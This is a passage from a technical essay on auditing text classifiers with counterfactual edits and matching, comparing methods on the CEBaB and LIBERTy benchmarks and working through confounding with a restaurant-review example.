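A short derivation shows how much depends on the labels. Suppose that a generator g has learned the restaurant reviews perfectly, and that the analyst gives it only the service label and a random list z, drawn independently of that label. The reviews g(z, 1) then have the same distribution as real reviews with a service complaint, and the reviews g(z, 0) have the same distribution as the rest. It follows that

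E[f(g(z, 1))] − E[f(g(z, 0))] = E[f(X) | T = 1] − E[f(X) | T = 0]

The right-hand side is the unadjusted difference, so even a perfect generator would return −0.46, and making its reviews more realistic wouldn't help. If the analyst also supplies the food label, the generator returns the unadjusted difference within each level of that label, and these differences average −0.10. If the analyst instead supplies the diner's thumbs up or down, the result is −0.28, the same as from comparing reviews with the same rating.

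Dec-CaCE probably succeeded largely because its generator received the confounder as an input. In the bars, digits and scenes, Goyal and colleagues had made the concept correlate with the class label, and they gave the generator that label. The result is good evidence that a generator can hold a labeled confounder fixed even when few images show the rarer combinations of concept and class, but it provides little evidence about unlabeled confounders.

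### Reviews that people rewrote

People can rewrite a review without knowing how often complaints occur together. Abraham and colleagues' collection, CEBaB, has 15,089 texts, including crowdworkers' edits. Five workers judged what each text said about each aspect of the meal. For 99% of the edits, the majority agreed that the edited aspect had the intended value, but this check doesn't cover the aspects that the editor didn't mean to change.

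With such pairs, an auditor can measure how a classifier reacts to an edit. Abraham and colleagues trained a BERT model to predict ratings from one to five stars. Changing the service from bad to good raised the model's average rating by 1.42 stars, compared with 0.98 for human raters. For food, the increases were nearly equal, at 1.90 and 1.84. The model therefore gave service more weight than people did. It may have learned this from the correlation between good service and good food, but the edited pairs show only that the effect exists and can't identify its cause.

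Abraham and colleagues used the pairs to test six explanation methods, including the unadjusted difference, TCAV, INLP and CausaLM. As a baseline, they added a crude form of *matching*, which uses a real input as the substitute. To predict the effect of an edit, the baseline randomly picks an original review whose predicted labels for the four aspects match those of the edited review. It then subtracts the classifier's output for the unedited review from its output for the picked one. Overall, this baseline was the best method for predicting the size of effects and tied with INLP as the best for predicting their direction.

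However, the baseline used predicted labels for all four aspects and the direction of the change, while TCAV, INLP and CausaLM used neither at this stage. CausaLM and INLP can also estimate only the effect of removing a concept, not of changing it, for example from bad service to good. So the result is clearer evidence that knowing the other concepts helps than that any one of the other methods is flawed.

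### Edits by a language model, and better matches

Human edits are too expensive for most audits. Gat and colleagues used ChatGPT to make the edits while holding the confounders fixed. They also trained T5, a much smaller language model, on pairs of original and human-edited reviews.

As an alternative, they improved the matching. A program takes the real reviews that have the new value of the target concept and picks the one most similar to the original review. This can be up to 1,000 times faster than generating a text, and the substitute is always a review someone actually wrote. But the result depends on how similarity is defined. In the running example, matching reviews at random gives an estimate of −0.46 on average, and matching them on the food complaint gives −0.10. Matching makes the earlier comparison within groups one review at a time, so it also requires the right confounders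 and enough reviews of each kind.

Gat and colleagues trained an encoder to judge similarity. Around each review, they collected four kinds of text:

- edits by ChatGPT that changed only the target concept
- real reviews with the same values for the confounders
- edits that changed some other concept
- real reviews with different values for the confounders.

The encoder learns to rank them in that order. ChatGPT is needed only during training, and afterwards the encoder searches the pool by itself.

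They compared these methods on CEBaB for five classifiers. The error averages three measures of the distance between the estimated and true changes in the predicted ratings, so 0 is perfect. The second column averages over ten edits or matches for each review.

| Source of the substitute | Error with one | Error with ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
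| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Match by the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Match on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Match by a general-purpose encoder (RoBERTa) | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random match | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Match on the propensity score | 0.70 | 0.57 |

Editing the input works much better than matching. Much of matching's error seems to come from the pool of candidate matches. When Gat and colleagues added the human-edited versions to the pool, their encoder's error fell from 0.52 to 0.09, so the encoder usually picked a good substitute when there was one.

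Propensity scores did worse than chance, probably because of the overlap problem described earlier. Gat and colleagues computed the scores from the full text, which nearly always reveals the target concept. The closest match for a review with bad service is then the good-service review that is least clear about the service, and the two may have nothing else in common.

Averaging over ten matches helped every method because it evens out accidental differences, such as praise for the dessert. But it can't remove a difference that all ten matches share.

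### Texts from a known causal graph

For LIBERTy, the January 2026 benchmark, Toker and colleagues replaced the human editors with a process they had fully specified. LIBERTy contains the posts about symptoms and the personal statements discussed earlier, as well as interviews with nurses. A classifier uses each interview to predict whether the nurse will experience violence at work.

Each text starts with a set of equations that give each concept's value as a function of its causes and a random number. The program then draws a persona, with details such as hobbies, and a template taken from a real kind of document. GPT-4o writes the text from the concept values, persona and template, with its random word choice switched off.

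To produce the counterfactual version, the program keeps the same random numbers, persona and template, changes the target concept, and recalculates every concept that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes the text again. In one interview, changing a nurse's gender from male to female also moved the nurse from a psychiatric ward to intensive care, because gender affects the department in that graph. Age, race and years of experience stayed the same. Thirteen annotators rated how believable such pairs were as two versions of one text, and the average rating was 4.44 out of 5.

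Toker and colleagues tested eight methods on five classifiers. They trained three language models on the task (DeBERTa, T5 and Qwen-2.5) and only prompted two general-purpose models (Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o). They used Gemini 1.5 Pro, now several generations old, to make the edits. Their ordering score, order-faithfulness, is the same one they used to compare instructions.

| Method | Average error | Ordering score |
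|---|---|---|
| Match by an encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Match on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Match on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Match by a sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Match by a general-purpose encoder (DeBERTa) | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (posts about symptoms only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The eighth method, ConceptShap, gives only an overall ranking of the concepts, and it had the lowest ranking score on all three datasets.

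On LIBERTy, edits scored worse than every form of matching, although they had scored best by a wide margin on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the reference texts were made. In CEBaB, people wrote them by making small changes to short reviews, which is much like what a language model does when asked for an edit. A good score on CEBaB may therefore show that the model's edits resemble human ones. In LIBERTy, the reference texts follow from equations that the editing model has no access to, while the matches are chosen from texts that those equations produced.

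The theorem by Gat and colleagues that counterfactual methods always rank effects correctly assumes that errors average zero. LIBERTy gives a reason to doubt this assumption. If it held, edits should rank the concepts almost perfectly when averaged over many texts, but their ranking scores were 0.77 for the interviews, 0.60 for the personal statements and 0.48 for the posts about symptoms. Some failures would matter in an audit. For example, race had the third-largest total effect on GPT-4o's ratings of personal statements, but neither the edits nor the best matching method put it in the top three.

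### Do the two benchmarks measure different effects?

A less damaging explanation for the reversal is that the two benchmarks measure different effects. CEBaB's references are direct effects, because its editors kept everything else constant, while LIBERTy's are total effects. An edit that changed only the target concept could therefore estimate the direct effect accurately and still score badly on LIBERTy.

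The posts about symptoms provide a test. In their causal graph, five of the seven symptoms affect no other concept, so their direct and total effects are equal. If the difference between direct and total effects were the main problem, edits should do best on these posts. They do worst:

| Dataset | Edits: error | Edits: ordering score | Best matching: error | Best matching: ordering score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
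| Interviews with nurses | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| Personal statements | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| Posts about symptoms | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.75 |

Matching on predicted concept labels provides further evidence. It looks for texts in which all the other concepts have the same values, so it is also meant to estimate a direct effect, yet it performs better than the edits on all three datasets. The difference between the two kinds of effect may still make the edits perform somewhat worse on the other two datasets, where more concepts have consequences.

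An ordering score of 0.36 is worse than guessing, and for Llama-3.1 the score on these posts was only 0.10. Inaccuracy alone would not usually push scores below chance, but ties could. If two edits both leave the classifier's output unchanged, their estimated effects are equal, which agrees with neither possible order. If ties are the cause, many of the edits were too weak to change the output, but Toker and colleagues don't report checking this.

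The comparison also favors matching in some ways. Each matching estimate averages over three texts. On CEBaB, using ten matches instead of one lowered matching's errors by 0.06 to 0.13, so averaging could account for part of the 0.21 gap between edits and the best matching method. That method's encoder is also a DeBERTa model trained on the same task as the classifiers. The method's error was 0.16 when the classifier was DeBERTa, but 0.48 when it was GPT-4o. For GPT-4o's ratings of personal statements, edits had the lowest error of all the methods, at 0.43.

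This encoder's success is puzzling, because on CEBaB an encoder trained to predict the rating did no better than random matching. Such training favors information about the label, which the target concept helps to determine, so the encoder may match reviews on a consequence of the concept and miss part of its effect. Take the version of the running example in which M, the harshness of the text about the service, lowers the score by 0.1 per unit. Suppose M is spread evenly between 0 and 2 for diners who mean to complain, and between −1 and 1 for the others. An encoder that recorded only the score would match a complaint with M = 0.5 to a satisfied diner's text with the same M, so the estimated effect for that pair would be zero. Only complaints with M above 1 have no exact counterpart. Averaged over all the reviews, the estimate would be −0.025 instead of −0.10.

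The encoder trained on the task was the best choice on LIBERTy but one of the worst on CEBaB, so an auditor with a new dataset can't assume it will work well. Toker and colleagues suggest that training on the task makes the neighbors more meaningful. But a trained encoder also records information other than the score, and that information may differ between CEBaB's short reviews by real diners and LIBERTy's long texts, which GPT-4o wrote from a list of concepts.

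Matching on predicted labels can leave some confounding in place because some of the labels are wrong. For the posts about symptoms, the program that predicted the concepts was right 90.1% of the time. In the running example, random mistakes in 10% of the food labels left nearly half of the confounding.

### Edits that change too much

Matton and colleagues published some of the mistakes GPT-4o made when editing questions. One question described a Black man fidgeting with his pockets and a White woman asking about prices, and asked which of them was trying to buy drugs. GPT-4o was supposed to swap only their races, but it produced a White woman who fidgeted and a Black man who asked about prices, which swapped their genders too. Any change in the answer could therefore come from race, gender or both. In a medical question, GPT-4o was supposed to delete the patient's vital signs but also deleted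 the body mass index.

Sometimes two concepts on the list refer to the same words, so an edit can't delete one and keep the other. For example, GPT-4o listed "reason for the visit" and "symptoms" as separate concepts for a patient with a heart attack.

Rewriting can also change things unrelated to any listed concept, such as by correcting typos. In their work on reward models, Reber and colleagues address this by rewriting each text twice, first to change the target concept and then to change it back. They compare the two rewritten texts, so changes common to all rewriting cancel out. Dec-CaCE has a similar advantage because it compares two generated images. Neither approach helps if the food and service complaints are added and removed together.

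### Deleting a concept or replacing it

An editor can delete a concept from a text or change its value. After a deletion, a classifier may still be able to infer the concept from the remaining text.

Suppose that every review in the running example says whether the service was good or bad. If an edited review is silent about the service, the classifier behaves as if it had guessed from the food. It treats bad service as 80% likely after a food complaint and 20% likely otherwise. Its score is

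f = 0.9 − 0.1S − 0.6Z

where S is 1 for bad service, 0 for good service, and 0.8 or 0.2 for silence. Take a review that complains about both. Replacing the service complaint with praise raises the score from 0.20 to 0.30. Deleting it raises the score only to 0.22, because the food complaint still suggests bad service. Over all the reviews with a service complaint, deletion raises the score by 0.032 on average and replacement by 0.10. The more strongly the two complaints go together, the less a deletion reveals.

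The same can happen when an auditor deletes an applicant's race but leaves a name that suggests it. If the classifier's output hardly changes, the auditor might conclude that race doesn't matter, even though the classifier can still infer it from the name. A careless deletion can leave even more information, as when GPT-4o removed the word "man" from one medical question but left "he" and "his".

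Replacement is less affected because the new text states a value, so the classifier has less to infer. If an application says "White", the classifier can use that statement as well as the name. But the name can still suggest a different race, and if such combinations were rare in training, the classifier may respond to them erratically.

Deleting a concept and replacing it can also measure different effects. Matton and colleagues asked language models which of two men helping with a bake sale was generally incompetent. One man was rich, and the other had a low income and had asked for help with the measurements. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always answered that this couldn't be determined.

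When the references to wealth were deleted, both GPT models often named the man who had asked for help. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which makes the models reluctant to judge people when their social status is mentioned. When the two men's wealth was swapped instead, GPT-3.5 became more than twice as likely to name the man who had asked for help, who was now the rich one. Deletion measured the effect of mentioning wealth at all, so an auditor who wants to know whether a model treats rich and poor people differently needs to swap who is rich instead.

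### Changing two concepts together

Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated, and they suggest that future work change several concepts at once. The meaning of the resulting estimate depends on how the classifier uses the concepts.

Suppose that a hiring classifier lowers an applicant's score by 0.2 if either an explicit statement or the name reveals the applicant's race. If an application contains both, deleting only one doesn't change the score, but deleting both raises it by 0.2. The joint edit is therefore the right one for an auditor who wants to know whether race affects the score, however the application reveals it.

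In the running example, removing both complaints from a review raises its score from 0.20 to 0.90. This joint edit would mislead, because it can't show that the service complaint accounts for only 0.10 of the increase. Names pose the same problem, because a classifier might respond to an unusual name for reasons unrelated to race.

The auditor can separate these cases by running f on all four versions: the original, one with only the first concept changed, one with only the second changed, and one with both changed. For the hiring classifier, the three changes in the score are 0, 0 and 0.2, which shows that the statement and the name are interchangeable. For a restaurant review that contains both complaints, they are 0.10, 0.60 and 0.70, which shows two separate effects that add up. Observed reviews allow the same comparison only if they include all four combinations. The auditor can write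 the missing ones, but f's scores on combinations absent from its training data may be a poor guide to how it scores ordinary reviews.
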